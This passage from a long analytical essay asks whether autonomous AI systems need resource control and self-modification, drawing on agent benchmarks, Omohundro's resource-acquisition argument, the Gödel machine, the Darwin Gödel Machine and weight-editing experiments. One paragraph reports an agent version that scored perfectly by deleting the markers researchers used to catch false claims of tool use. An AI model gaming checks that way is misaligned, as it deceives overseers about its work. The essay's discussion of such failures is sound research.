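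Interruptions from outside can even help people. In 2002, Tom Manly and colleagues asked ten patients with similar difficulties to divide their time among a set of routine hotel jobs. The patients performed about as well as healthy volunteers when occasional tones reminded them to think about what they were doing. The tones didn't indicate which job to do next, so the patients could still choose for themselves once prompted. To make a machine switch tasks at sensible times, a designer may need to add only a timer and a routine for reviewing what remains.

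### Tests in which the world keeps moving

Many tests of AI agents pause while the agent computes, which makes resource control largely unnecessary. Comparing these tests with versions that keep running shows how much the agents depend on the pause.

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 50 games and web tasks, such as winning an auction before it closes without bidding more than $3,600. With the clock paused, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks at high reasoning effort. With the clock running, they completed 14% and 24%, respectively. More reasoning effort helped all six models compared when the clock was paused, but had mixed effects under time pressure.

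Slow computers explain part of the fall. To separate their effect from the models' use of time, Tang and colleagues also ran the tasks on a clock that advanced one second for every 64 tokens the model generated, whatever the computer's speed. Opus 5 then completed 30% of tasks and Gemini 34%, still less than half their paused scores. Poor resource control may not explain the whole gap, because some tasks may need more reasoning than the clock allows, however well the model uses its time.

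The human participants succeeded 72.0% of the time in the games, compared with 31.7% for the best model. On the web tasks, they succeeded only 7.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra, perhaps because people needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules. Failing such a timed task therefore doesn't show that a system is below human level.

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a game of Snake in which a model chose a left turn that was safe for the board position it was given. The model took 824 milliseconds to answer, but the snake moved every 667, so the snake went one square further before turning and then hit an obstacle. Across six kinds of game, GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response, while a model called Jev took about half a second. GPT-6.1 Sol did better than Jev in five of the six when the games paused for it. When the games kept running,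 GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.51 on a 100-point scale of progress and Jev averaged 13.51.

Speed alone was not enough, because some equally fast models did much worse than Jev. Pan and colleagues therefore had GPT-6.1 Sol study Jev's failures between games, test corrections in paused games and write short instructions for Jev to follow. After two rounds, Jev averaged 24.19 without help during play. Evidently, another system can do much of the thinking for a fast decision beforehand. The explorer has no teacher on Mars, but it could do something similar by reviewing its mistakes while parked at night. It would then have to decide when it is safe to stop and think, or follow a rule for this.

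Robots can also meet deadlines by leaving fast decisions to a separate part. Ymir, the architecture that ignores data by switching modules off, has lower layers that react faster than the layers above them. Berman's team found that a language model would need to issue about 83 commands a second to control a legged robot's joints directly in real time. In July 2026, models without reasoning managed 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second. The researchers therefore paused the simulator between commands to test how well the models could do without time pressure. The models did better when they only had to steer and a pretrained controller moved the legs. With this design, the robot keeps its balance without needing quick decisions from the language model.

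*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, controlling a simulated humanoid, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That score is evidence of real-time control only to the extent that the simulated world keeps moving while the model computes. Most of the ten tasks require little speed anyway, since a chessboard or an abacus doesn't change while the robot waits. Fitting a part to a cart on a conveyor may be an exception, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded at it every time.

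The difference matters more when objects move. The usual versions of two robot tests, DOMINO and PhysMani-Bench, pause the scene while the program computes. *FoveaWAM* (2026) points out that a real ball could roll 18 centimetres during a 200-millisecond computation. It introduces a test in which the scene never pauses and targets move at up to 1.14 metres per second. A robot can compensate for a known delay by aiming at where the ball will be, which requires it to predict the ball's motion but not to decide how long to compute.

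### Budgets that last for days or months

Long jobs rarely require decisions within a second, but they give an agent more opportunities to waste money and effort. In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs released in February 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for months. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock and sets prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, finished with about $2,200 in money and stock on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it.

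Every model also had runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or became absorbed in irrelevant problems, and rarely recovered. These failures weren't clearly related to when the model's context filled up, so running out of memory probably wasn't the main cause. The scores are old, but the failures show that an agent can make good individual decisions and still lose control of a long job.

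Vending-Bench tests control of money and stock much better than control of computation. Simulated time passes when the agent uses a tool or waits for the next day, but not while it deliberates, so long deliberation costs the simulated business nothing. An employer pays for that deliberation, and a test that omits this expense can favour an agent that wastes computation.

R&D World describes a test in which research agents had six days and $3,000 each. They could review literature, write code and run experiments, but they repeatedly pursued weak hypotheses, and reviewers rejected their papers. Software can easily keep an agent within its budget by stopping it when the money runs out, but abandoning a poor idea early, while there is still money for a better one, is much harder. These results don't show whether the agents allocated their effort badly or couldn't tell which ideas were weak, and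 the two problems would need different remedies.

Failed attempts are also expensive for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that evaluates robot-control models, estimates that the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a test with real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computation, including failed attempts. An average attempt therefore takes about three minutes and costs about $12, and nine-tenths of the time and money goes on attempts that fail. A model that recognised a hopeless attempt halfway through and stopped could save almost half of what is spent on failures without getting any better at the tasks.

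### Managing resources and acquiring more

A system can use the same calculation to decide how to use its computer and to work out what a faster one would be worth. If the explorer's processor were twice as fast, the thought that took four seconds in the rockslide would take two, and the net value would rise from 0.69 to 0.77. With a processor four times as fast, the explorer would do better to complete all the thinking that used to take eight seconds, for a net value of 0.82.

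Stephen Omohundro generalised this point in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, arguing that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable system a reason to acquire more resources, unless its designers act to prevent this. This is a serious argument that such systems may try to acquire resources, but it doesn't show that they need to. More computation would have improved the explorer's prospects in the rockslide, but the robot could choose sensibly with the processor it had.

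A system can manage resources well without the power to acquire more. A delegated worker with a fixed budget can decide which papers to read first. GenericAgent, for example, chose maintenance jobs overnight under a policy that forbade it to spend money. An employer who wants a worker to set good priorities therefore doesn't have to let it buy computing power, open accounts or recruit other agents. If the budget is too small for the job, the worker can say so and wait for an answer.

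The explorer may need to acquire energy, because a robot with a ten-day battery can't complete a hundred-day mission without recharging. This depends on what its makers supply. NASA's Curiosity rover gets its electricity from the heat of the plutonium it carries, so it doesn't have to collect energy on Mars. A need to recharge also doesn't support the much broader claim that the robot must keep increasing its power or computation.

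### What each system has to control

| Kind of control | Question-answering system | Delegated worker | Unattended explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting what to process | Needed in practice for hard questions | Needed, though simple rules may do for some of it | Needed |
| Acting before deadlines that events impose | Not needed | Usually needed only over hours or days | Needed if threats develop quickly; fast reflexes may do |
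| Dividing time and computation between tasks | Not needed; the user or developer can do it | Needed unless the employer sets the schedule | Needed, though rules written in advance may do much of it |
| Acquiring more resources | Not needed | Not needed with an adequate budget | Needed for energy if its supply won't last |

The case for resource control is strong for the explorer because its computer is finite, its options compete and nobody outside can choose between them in time. Such control is therefore physically necessary wherever the robot can survive only by changing how it uses its resources as conditions change. No single mechanism is necessary, because competing programs, a fixed order of procedures, a timer and an explicit estimate of the value of computation can each provide part of that control.

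The delegated worker's need to control its resources depends more on its budget. A worker with a day to check one journal can work in almost any order, but a worker with an hour to check two hundred may never reach the one that has just published a correction if it reads them alphabetically. An evaluator should therefore give the worker more than it can finish, add an urgent task halfway through, and include one task that can't succeed. Time spent thinking should count against the time limit, and the evaluator should measure the time and computation used for thinking as well as the quality of the survey.

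## Testing the case for self-modification

A system can use its time and computation well while still working exactly as its makers designed it to. The claim that autonomy requires self-modification therefore means little until someone specifies which parts of itself a system must change.

Suppose the delegated worker keeps finding a journal's page empty. The shallowest change it could make is to add a rule to its stored instructions, "Try the archive page first". A deeper change would be to alter the code around its model, perhaps by adding a program that checks every journal at midnight. It could also change the model's weights or its architecture, which includes the number of layers in the network and the connections between them. Or it could design a successor, a separate system that takes over the job.

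Deeper changes don't always have bigger effects. One bad sentence in an instruction file can ruin a week's work, while small changes to thousands of weights may make no noticeable difference.

The system also has to direct the change itself. If a fixed training rule adjusts the robot explorer's weights after every slip, the robot is learning, but it hasn't chosen to change anything. MIT News describes a borderline case, a framework called SEAL, in which a language model writes its own study material and chooses how fast to learn from it and how many times to go over it, but an ordinary training program works out how to update each weight.

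### Why a fixed program can do the same work

Any program that rewrites itself has an equivalent that doesn't. A programmer can make one by giving a copy of the program, as data, to a second program called an interpreter, which carries out the copy's instructions one by one. When an instruction would change the program, the interpreter changes the copy and continues. It gives the same answers as the original program but never alters its own code. Most Python code runs on an interpreter.

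The interpreter is a counterexample to the claim that a program must, as a matter of logic, be able to rewrite itself. It is weaker evidence against a physical need for self-modification, because interpreting takes longer. If the interpreter needs ten steps for each step in the copy, a decision that would have taken the explorer four seconds takes 40, and the rockslide arrives before the explorer has decided.

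A defender can reply that the copy has changed, so the system did modify itself. That depends on whether the copy is part of the system's workings or its knowledge. Wang raised the same difficulty with his two programs that store one rule in different places. If the copy is knowledge, the system only learned something. If "workings" covers any stored information that affects behaviour, then a worker that notes a journal's new address has modified itself, and the claim adds almost nothing to the case for learning. It adds something only if it is about the deeper changes.

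### The 2012 dispute

Thórisson and Helgasson accepted in their review that autonomy was conceivable without meta-learning, their word for self-modification, but later called meta-learning necessary in their reply to critics. Two of those critics, Ryan McCall and Stan Franklin, who worked on the LIDA architecture, agreed that people, at least, have to monitor and regulate their own learning. But they saw no justification for an agent making major changes to its own architecture. They asked whether anyone had shown that an agent performed better after changing its workings in real time, and warned that such a change could leave the agent inoperable, much as a change in a human brain can produce epilepsy.

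They also asked why meta-learning was a research priority when nobody had yet built a human-level system. They suggested that the best form of meta-learning for the foreseeable future might be for people to keep designing and testing architectures.

Thórisson and Helgasson answered the last point by arguing that such a system would be too complex to write by hand. On safety, they distinguished random changes, which would probably be catastrophic, from directed changes that a system has simulated and evaluated beforehand. They also conceded that fixed structures and operating principles limit the brain and prevent people from deliberately changing their own architecture, which weakens the strong version of their claim.

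If so, people are a counterexample, because they handle the full range of human tasks without redesigning their brains. Experience reshapes a child's brain, as van der Velde pointed out, but the child doesn't plan the changes. An adult can't choose the strength of a particular connection between two brain cells, which would be the closest human equivalent of editing a weight. But people often change their own instructions, by making checklists, adopting rules and giving up bad habits, so the counterexample doesn't apply to the shallowest form of self-modification.

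Włodzisław Duch disagreed, writing that artificial general intelligence requires meta-learning, but he meant something closer to the way a brain recombines existing modules for new tasks. A system could do this with a fixed overall design.

Wang thought that every system needs an "invariant core", however autonomous it is, and that letting a system modify more of its parts doesn't necessarily make it more intelligent. Thórisson and Helgasson accepted that a system needs a core, or at least some fixed low-level operating principles, if people want it to be predictable. They added that a system able to modify itself has more potential than a static one. That is plausible and gives a reason to want self-modification, but it doesn't show that a system needs it, because a static system may already be able to do everything its job requires.

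### Training, the missing third option

The complexity argument rests on the assumption that if people can't write a system by hand, the system has to construct itself. In his 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, Thórisson presented this as a choice between two methodologies. "Constructionist" researchers build each module by hand, while "constructivist" researchers supply a small seed from which the system grows. He put every existing approach to AI in the first group and thought that only the second had a chance of producing general intelligence. When Muehlhauser asked about extending techniques such as deep learning, Thórisson said a bottom-up approach with no direction or rough theory was essentially a blind search.

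Large-scale training fits neither description. People write a fairly short training program, which then adjusts each weight in the network by the rule

> new weight = old weight − step size × slope

where the slope is how fast the model's error rises as that weight increases. If the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, training lowers the weight by 0.02. The program repeats this for billions of weights over trillions of words. No programmer chooses any of the final values, and the model doesn't choose them either. The search isn't blind, because the slope shows which way to move each weight.

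Thórisson was therefore right that nobody could write such a system by hand, but drew the wrong conclusion from this. Even people who deny that language models have human-level intelligence would have to admit that these models are far broader than any hand-built system of 2014.

Thórisson could still object that breadth isn't autonomy. *Machines with Autonomy & General Intelligence* (Thórisson, 2017) defines self-adaptation as a system changing its operation, behaviour or structure to better achieve its own goals in a particular environment. In the interview, he argued that a system without introspection and self-programming couldn't grow, and so couldn't handle new tasks or environments. The evidence counts against that claim. GPT-6 Astra worked out the controls and aims of most of ARC Prize's unfamiliar games without any change to its weights during play. But it depended on its notes and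 earlier reasoning, so the games don't rule out a need for the shallowest kind of self-modification. They also don't settle what an explorer would need in a place far stranger than a puzzle game.

### The Gödel machine

The most careful design for a system that can change everything about itself is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he set out in the 2000s and named after the logician Kurt Gödel. The machine starts with an ordinary program for doing its job and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, its goals and what its makers know about the environment. It may replace any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that

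> expected score if it switches now > expected score if it keeps searching

Suppose the explorer's route planner takes two minutes per trip and a new one would take one minute. With 200 trips left, the new planner would save 200 minutes, and installing it takes ten. If the machine can prove that both planners always return the same routes, it can prove that the change saves a net 190 minutes. It must also show that waiting for a still better planner wouldn't be worth more, so it doesn't automatically adopt the first improvement it finds.

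The route planner is an easy case because the proof concerns only programs. Proving that a new way of crossing wet rock is safer requires axioms about the rock, and the explorer's makers don't know where it will land. Faster proof searchers would help with changes like the route planner's but couldn't supply the missing facts about the rock.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem also limits the machine. Any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to skip any useful change whose value it can't prove. In practice, the time that proofs take is a bigger obstacle, and nobody has built a full Gödel machine that does useful work.

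The Gödel machine is also poor support for the claim that self-modification is necessary. A Gödel machine that never finds a suitable proof keeps its first program. If that program is good enough for the job, the machine does the job without modifying itself.

### AERA and the interview

Thórisson's group dropped the demand for proof. AERA consists of many programs, each small enough that the system can predict how long it will take to run. Many of them are models that predict one event from another. AERA writes new models from what it observes and evaluates them by how well they predict.

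*Autonomous Acquisition of Situated Natural Communication* (Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments behind the TV-style interview. AERA watched two people discuss the cost and pollution involved in recycling cans, bottles, newspaper, plastic and wood. Its makers had given it a small set of basic concepts and the high-level goals of the interviewer and the guest, but no grammar. After 20 hours it had a vocabulary of 100 words, understood pointing and words such as "it", and could take part in an unscripted interview with a person without making mistakes.

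This partly answers McCall and Franklin, who had asked for a demonstration that such changes help. But AERA's makers wrote the method it uses to form and judge its models. AERA itself wrote only stored instructions, which are far from the architectural changes that McCall and Franklin doubted. The experiment also covered a narrow subject and didn't test whether a system that stored the same knowledge differently could have done as well.

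### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) replaced proof with testing in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They began with one coding agent, a frozen language model with simple tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, their software picked an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. A language model read the record of that agent's failures and proposed an improvement, and the agent then made the change in its own code. Any new version that could still edit code joined the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent, because a later improvement may depend on a change that didn't help at first.

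After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a set of real software repairs, up from 20.0% for the original. In a separate run on exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes included better tools for viewing and editing parts of files, and a step that produces several solutions and chooses between them. The gains were smaller when the original agent made all the changes instead of the improved agents. Getting better at coding therefore seems to have made the agents better at improving themselves.

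But human engineers also make changes like these to coding agents every week. The model's weights stayed the same, and the researchers kept the tests and the rules for choosing parents fixed. A side experiment showed a good reason for doing so. The researchers asked for versions that would stop claiming to have used tools they hadn't used, and one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' software relied on to detect the false claims.

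### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues gave Qwen3.5, an open language model with 27 billion weights, a Python session in which it could read and change its own weights. They also gave it its graded answers to practice math problems. They blocked all ordinary training, so the model had to write every change as code. It could run itself 20 times per session, for example to compare its answers with and without an edit.

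The model's main fault was failing to stop. On one problem it repeated a single sentence 549 times until it ran out of room for an answer. In one session, it compared its internal activity on answers that finished and answers that didn't, and found a direction along which the two differed. It then weakened that direction by 5% in two of its weight matrices, the tables of numbers that make up a network. Accuracy on problems it had never seen rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

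In a second series, software tested each edit once on reserved problems before the model decided whether to keep it. The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions and submitted one in the other three. The best edit raised one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type and brought accuracy to 63.8%.

Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use rose and never fell over the eight sessions. But every session started from the original weights, so later improvements did not build on earlier ones. Three unrelated edits that all beat the original would appear in rising order by chance one time in six. The experiment shows that the model can improve itself once, which is impressive, but not that an improved model is better at making the next improvement.

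The smaller models in the family did much worse. The two-billion-weight model made no edits, and the four-billion-weight model made edits that broke it, then withdrew them. The nine-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero, the sort of failure McCall and Franklin had feared.

Fan and colleagues also had the 27-billion model repair a copy of itself after they overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise. The damaged copy solved nothing. The model found the faulty matrix, capped its extreme values and brought accuracy on text problems back to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. But it also capped values in 19 healthy matrices. Without those extra changes, accuracy would have reached 55.0%.

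The risk that radiation will corrupt an explorer's memory doesn't show that it needs this ability. An undamaged copy of the model did the diagnosis, and a robot that carries such a copy can restore the original weights from it.

The paper calls self-rewriting "a necessary step toward recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems keep producing better ones. Its own survey of earlier work makes that claim hard to accept. Other systems have improved by rewriting their code, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, or by training on their own outputs. In one case, a stronger model edited the weights of a much smaller one, so a system doesn't have to make the edit itself if something else can make it.

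### AI systems that help build their successors

The deepest form of self-modification produces a new system and leaves the original unchanged. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" for the full version, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor entirely autonomously. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet and wasn't inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

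AI already does a large part of the work of developing AI. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development in August, up from none in February. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. In about 90% of the work, Claude does at least large parts under close human direction. Around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company that month.

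OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that researchers gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

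A success rate of 46% is useful when a person can check the result and try again, but much less useful for a project nobody supervises. If a project required five such tasks, with no second attempts and an independent chance of success at each, an agent would complete all five about 2% of the time.

McCall and Franklin wrote that no architecture was remotely close to competing with people at designing architectures. That was fair in 2012 but is now out of date. Their practical suggestion has held up better, since people still direct and check the work.

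An autonomous system doesn't need to be able to design its successor. A system assigned to maintain a survey for six weeks gains nothing from a better model that arrives in the seventh. If a successor would help, the system's developers can build one with or without its involvement. At most, AI companies may come to depend on AI to keep making progress at an acceptable speed. That would be a practical need of the companies, and the system they build might be unable to design anything.

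### Useful changes and required ones

Suppose an employer will accept only a system that solves at least 60% of the problems Fan and colleagues used. The 27-billion-parameter model fails as released and passes after its best edit, so that model needs the edit to pass. But self-modification is necessary only if every possible system needs it, and a stronger model with frozen weights could also pass, in which case the employer could use that model instead.

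For the delegated worker, the case for changing stored instructions is fairly good. When a journal redesigns its site, the old search procedure stops working. If the worker had to spend an hour per journal working out a new procedure every morning, it would never get through two hundred journals, so it needs to save the new procedure unless its employer does. The case for deeper changes is much weaker. Anthropic cites a finding by METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can handle, that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. That is well short of six weeks, but nothing suggests that the model would need to rewrite its own weights to go further.

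The case for self-modification is stronger for the explorer because nobody can send it an update. In 2017, NASA engineers sent the Curiosity rover software that adjusts the speed of each wheel to reduce damage from sharp rocks. An explorer with the same problem would have to find its own solution.

A system might not have to change its program to adapt to a changed body. In the 2012 exchange, Antonio Chella described a starfish-shaped robot that Bongard and colleagues had built in 2006. The robot moves at random, records what happens and builds a model of its own body. If it is damaged, it updates the model. The robot can therefore adapt with a fixed method for revising what it knows about itself. Some kinds of damage or terrain may defeat any learning method its makers could install, but nobody has shown which ones, or that the robot could then find a better method than its makers had.

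| What the system changes | Question-answering system | Delegated worker | Unattended explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored instructions | Not needed | Needed in practice when old procedures fail, unless the employer revises them | Needed in practice |
| Surrounding code | Not needed | Useful, but not shown to be needed | Not shown to be needed, but more plausible |
| Weights | Not needed | Probably not needed | Not shown to be needed |
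| Architecture | Not needed | Not needed | Not shown to be needed; people manage without it |
| A successor | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

An employer can therefore let the worker edit its notes and procedures but forbid it to change its weights, and probably lose little. If the explorer's makers allow deeper changes, they have to prepare for an edit like the one that left the nine-billion-parameter model unable to solve anything. The robot should keep its previous version and go back to it when the new one fails its tests. It must not be able to modify the part that runs those tests and restores the old version, which is a good practical reason for Wang's invariant core.

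## Checking whether the list is complete

Even if every claim about the four capabilities passed its tests, an employer couldn't assume that a system with all four would do the job. If every system that does the job can learn, a system that can't learn will fail, but one that can learn might fail too. To show that the list is enough, we would have to show the reverse, that every system with all the listed abilities meets the target. One system that has them all and fails would refute that claim.

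The delegated worker could have lasting notes, sensible subgoals, good priorities and permission to rewrite its own procedures, but be unable to read graphs. Its survey would then be wrong wherever a paper reports its main result only in a figure. Adding graph reading to the list would fix this case but wouldn't show how many similar cases remain. Most lists also don't specify how much of each ability a system needs, so a worker could have every ability listed and still fail because it learns too slowly.

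### Five ways to make a list

You can look for gaps by comparing lists made by different methods. Allen Newell asked what functions a mind performs, and in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990) he set out thirteen conditions. Some, such as learning from experience and operating in real time, could apply to any explorer. Others require that a nervous system can produce the mind, an embryo can grow it and evolution can arrive at it. Those are fair demands on a theory of the human mind, which was Newell's subject, but a machine doesn't have to meet them.

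Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009), in *Cognitive architectures*, worked from software designs. They wrote that an architecture strictly needs only a few abilities, such as recognition and decision making, but that the whole set "seems required" for the full range of human activities. They connected many of the abilities to sources of knowledge. An agent learns about its surroundings through perception, about the implications of its situation through planning, reasoning and prediction, about what others know through communication, and about the past through memory and learning. Asking whether any of these sources is missing is an unusually good way to check a list for gaps. The four capabilities do poorly on this check because they include neither perception nor communication. But the check covers only knowledge, so it can miss abilities needed for action, such as a robot's ability to steer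 away from a cliff it has located.

Air traffic control supplied the next list. Bieger and Thórisson (2018), in *Requirements for General Intelligence*, complain that most earlier lists came from researchers' intuitions. They started from a job that people already do, guiding planes in to land. A machine that could learn anything a person can would be able to learn this job, so it would need whatever the job needs. They arrived at four groups of requirements:

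- learning in many ways, including from examples, rewards and teachers
- cumulative learning, which builds on old knowledge without erasing it
- flexibility when conditions or rules change
- decisions that people can understand

They call the result necessary but not necessarily sufficient or complete.

The method is good, but some of the requirements don't come from the job. One is that users can switch off individual tasks the system has learned. Human controllers guide planes safely even though nobody can switch off part of what they know. An airport would want this feature so that it could introduce a machine gradually, which is sensible but isn't part of guiding planes. Similarly, controllers' rules can change from day to day, and Bieger and Thórisson would rather have a system that learns than one that programmers must keep updating, but a system that read the current rules each morning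 might also cope.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results, mainly using factor analysis. This method groups tests together when the same people tend to do well or badly on them. For example, if people who remember stories well also remember word pairs well, but are no better than others at arithmetic, the two memory tests go in one group and arithmetic goes in another.

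Each of the ten abilities is worth ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

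Factor analysis can't find an ability that everyone has to the same degree, because there are no differences to compare. An examiner also supplies the task, so the tests can't show whether someone would have found anything to do unprompted. KD, who waited at home for his flatmates to cook, had a normal IQ. So the lack of goal generation on this list is weak evidence that a system can do without it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition excludes autonomous agency but doesn't state whether performing well when prompted is enough. The item closest to goal generation is probably the card-sorting test in which the player has to discover the rule, and it is worth one point in a hundred.

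Google DeepMind's list is the broadest. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, including studies of patients. It names eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning. It also includes problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of these. The list describes what a system can do without specifying how. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the total score.

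### What the lists include

| List | Learning | Goal generation | Resource control | Self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newell | Yes | Goal-directed behaviour, whoever sets the goals | Real-time operation | No |
| Langley and colleagues | Yes | Subgoals, through planning | Not a separate item | No; they define an architecture as what stays constant |
| Bieger and Thórisson | Yes, in many forms | Not a main group | Not a main group, though learning must keep up with events | Not a main group |
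| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes, as memory storage | No, apart from planning | Control of attention, and speed | No; "recursive AI" is a separate category |
| Burnell and colleagues | Yes | Goal setting | Attention and control of one's own thinking | Changes of strategy, not of code or weights |

Learning is the only one of the four capabilities that clearly appears on every list. Rewriting code or weights is not a main requirement on any of them. Hendrycks and colleagues define a separate category for AI that can sustain itself and acquire resources, and they think such systems could arrive before or after AGI.

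Several abilities that the four capabilities leave out keep returning.

| List | Memory | Perception | Reasoning | Social understanding | Monitoring one's own thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newell | Vast knowledge | Yes | Symbols and abstractions | Language and life in a community | Self-awareness |
| Langley and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Communication | Reflection |
| Bieger and Thórisson | Keeping old knowledge | Not a main group | Not a main group | Learning from teachers | Noticing its own limits |
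| Hendrycks and colleagues | Three of the ten abilities | Vision and hearing | Yes | Two points for inferring what others believe | Not a separate item |
| Burnell and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These additions need the same tests as the original four. Memory does well on them, partly because Nayebi proved that some tasks require it. Some form of perception is necessary whenever the right action depends on facts the system doesn't already have. The delegated worker has to monitor itself at least enough to know when to ask for help, and it has to understand the employer's answer. Social understanding is a poor candidate for a universal requirement, because an explorer that never meets anyone has no obvious use for it.

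The lists also disagree about what counts as having an ability. GPT-5 got no points for storing new memories, and Hendrycks and colleagues call using very long contexts to compensate a "capability contortion". They suggest that a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights might fix the problem. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, although they warn that a system allowed to search the internet during a history test isn't showing what it remembers. For someone delegating work, testing the whole system is the better choice, because a survey is just as accurate if the system kept notes while doing it.

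A list can also seem complete only because its headings are broad. When commentators named things missing from the 2012 review, Thórisson and Helgasson often fitted them into the existing categories. They treated creativity, which Duch had proposed, as a measure of how powerful a system's learning is. They classed van der Velde's "development" as learning that changes the system's structure. When Mavridis proposed social skills, they replied that social interaction is one of many domains in which a general system might have to work. Each answer is reasonable, but if "learning" covers both creativity and development, a designer who reads that a system must learn still doesn't know what to build.

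### Why agreement counts for little

Suppose each list had a 30% chance of including a particular ability that machines don't need. If five teams worked independently, the chance that all five would include it would be 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. If all five copied the same description of human beings, the chance would still be 30%.

The real lists are much closer to the second case. Newell was describing the human mind. Laird, who helped write the 2009 list, had developed Soar with Newell. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted CHC theory, and their co-author Kevin McGrew is one of the theory's main developers. Bieger and Thórisson took the layered structure of their list from the same theory, and Thórisson had also co-written the 2012 review. Burnell and colleagues also started from research on people, but they acknowledge that machines may not need every human ability and may have some that people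 lack, such as sensing distance with lasers.

They also call their ten faculties a hypothesis. A system that is weak in one faculty can't match the full range of human thinking, but nobody yet knows how much that would matter in a particular job. Good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and at the same time launched a public competition to build the missing evaluations.

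Even authors who start from the same theory can reach different lists. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), an earlier version of CHC theory had sixteen broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC theory, but scores generality as

> G = 0.5 × average cognitive score + 0.5 × sensorimotor score

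A system with perfect cognitive scores and no ability to sense or move would therefore get 50% here, while Hendrycks and colleagues could give a system with no motor skills 100%. The theory doesn't determine which score is right, because the disagreement is about whether a mind needs a body.

### Does autonomy need a body?

Antonio Chella argued in 2012 that an autonomous agent has to use its body in long, close interaction with its surroundings, so that what it is and does results from its own history. He also argued that the world gives meaning to the agent's internal symbols. He pointed to the octopus, whose arms contain part of the circuitry that controls them, and to Ecobot, a robot designed to find insects and turn them into energy. He also cited Lakoff and Núñez's argument that even mathematical ideas are rooted in the human body.

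Chella conceded that every program runs on some physical device, so no agent is completely without a body. He also conceded that a body alone isn't enough for autonomy, because insects use theirs superbly but, he thought, lack the cognition to count as autonomous.

Thórisson and Helgasson answered that they saw no reason to think intelligence needs a particular kind of body or environment. They agreed that more complex surroundings demand more intelligence, and that no virtual world was as complex as the real one. But they thought the development Chella described depended on learning as well as on the body. In reply to another critic, they said they found it very hard to imagine an intelligent system with no body. The two sides therefore differed mainly over how much the body matters.

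Whether a system needs a body depends on what "body" means. If any hardware counts, every machine has one and the requirement rules nothing out. If a body is whatever lets a system sense and act where its job is, the explorer needs sensors and some way to move, but the delegated worker needs only software that can open web pages and edit files. Chella meant something stronger, a history of physical interaction that shapes the agent. GPT-5 is a partial counterexample to that, because it got full marks in mathematics without such a history.

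GPT-5 learned from text by people who had bodies, so its makers may have supplied the benefit of a body from outside, but the system still didn't need a body of its own. A better defence of requiring a body is that passing a mathematics test isn't autonomy. Chella wrote that there was no empirical evidence that an agent without a body could be really autonomous, and that was fair in 2012. Software agents have since finished series of connected professional assignments by themselves, though not yet jobs lasting six weeks. People who become paralysed can keep their intelligence, but most of them grew up with working bodies, so their cases don't show whether intelligence needs a body to develop. On this evidence, a body doesn't belong on the worker's list.

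### Scoring nine architectures

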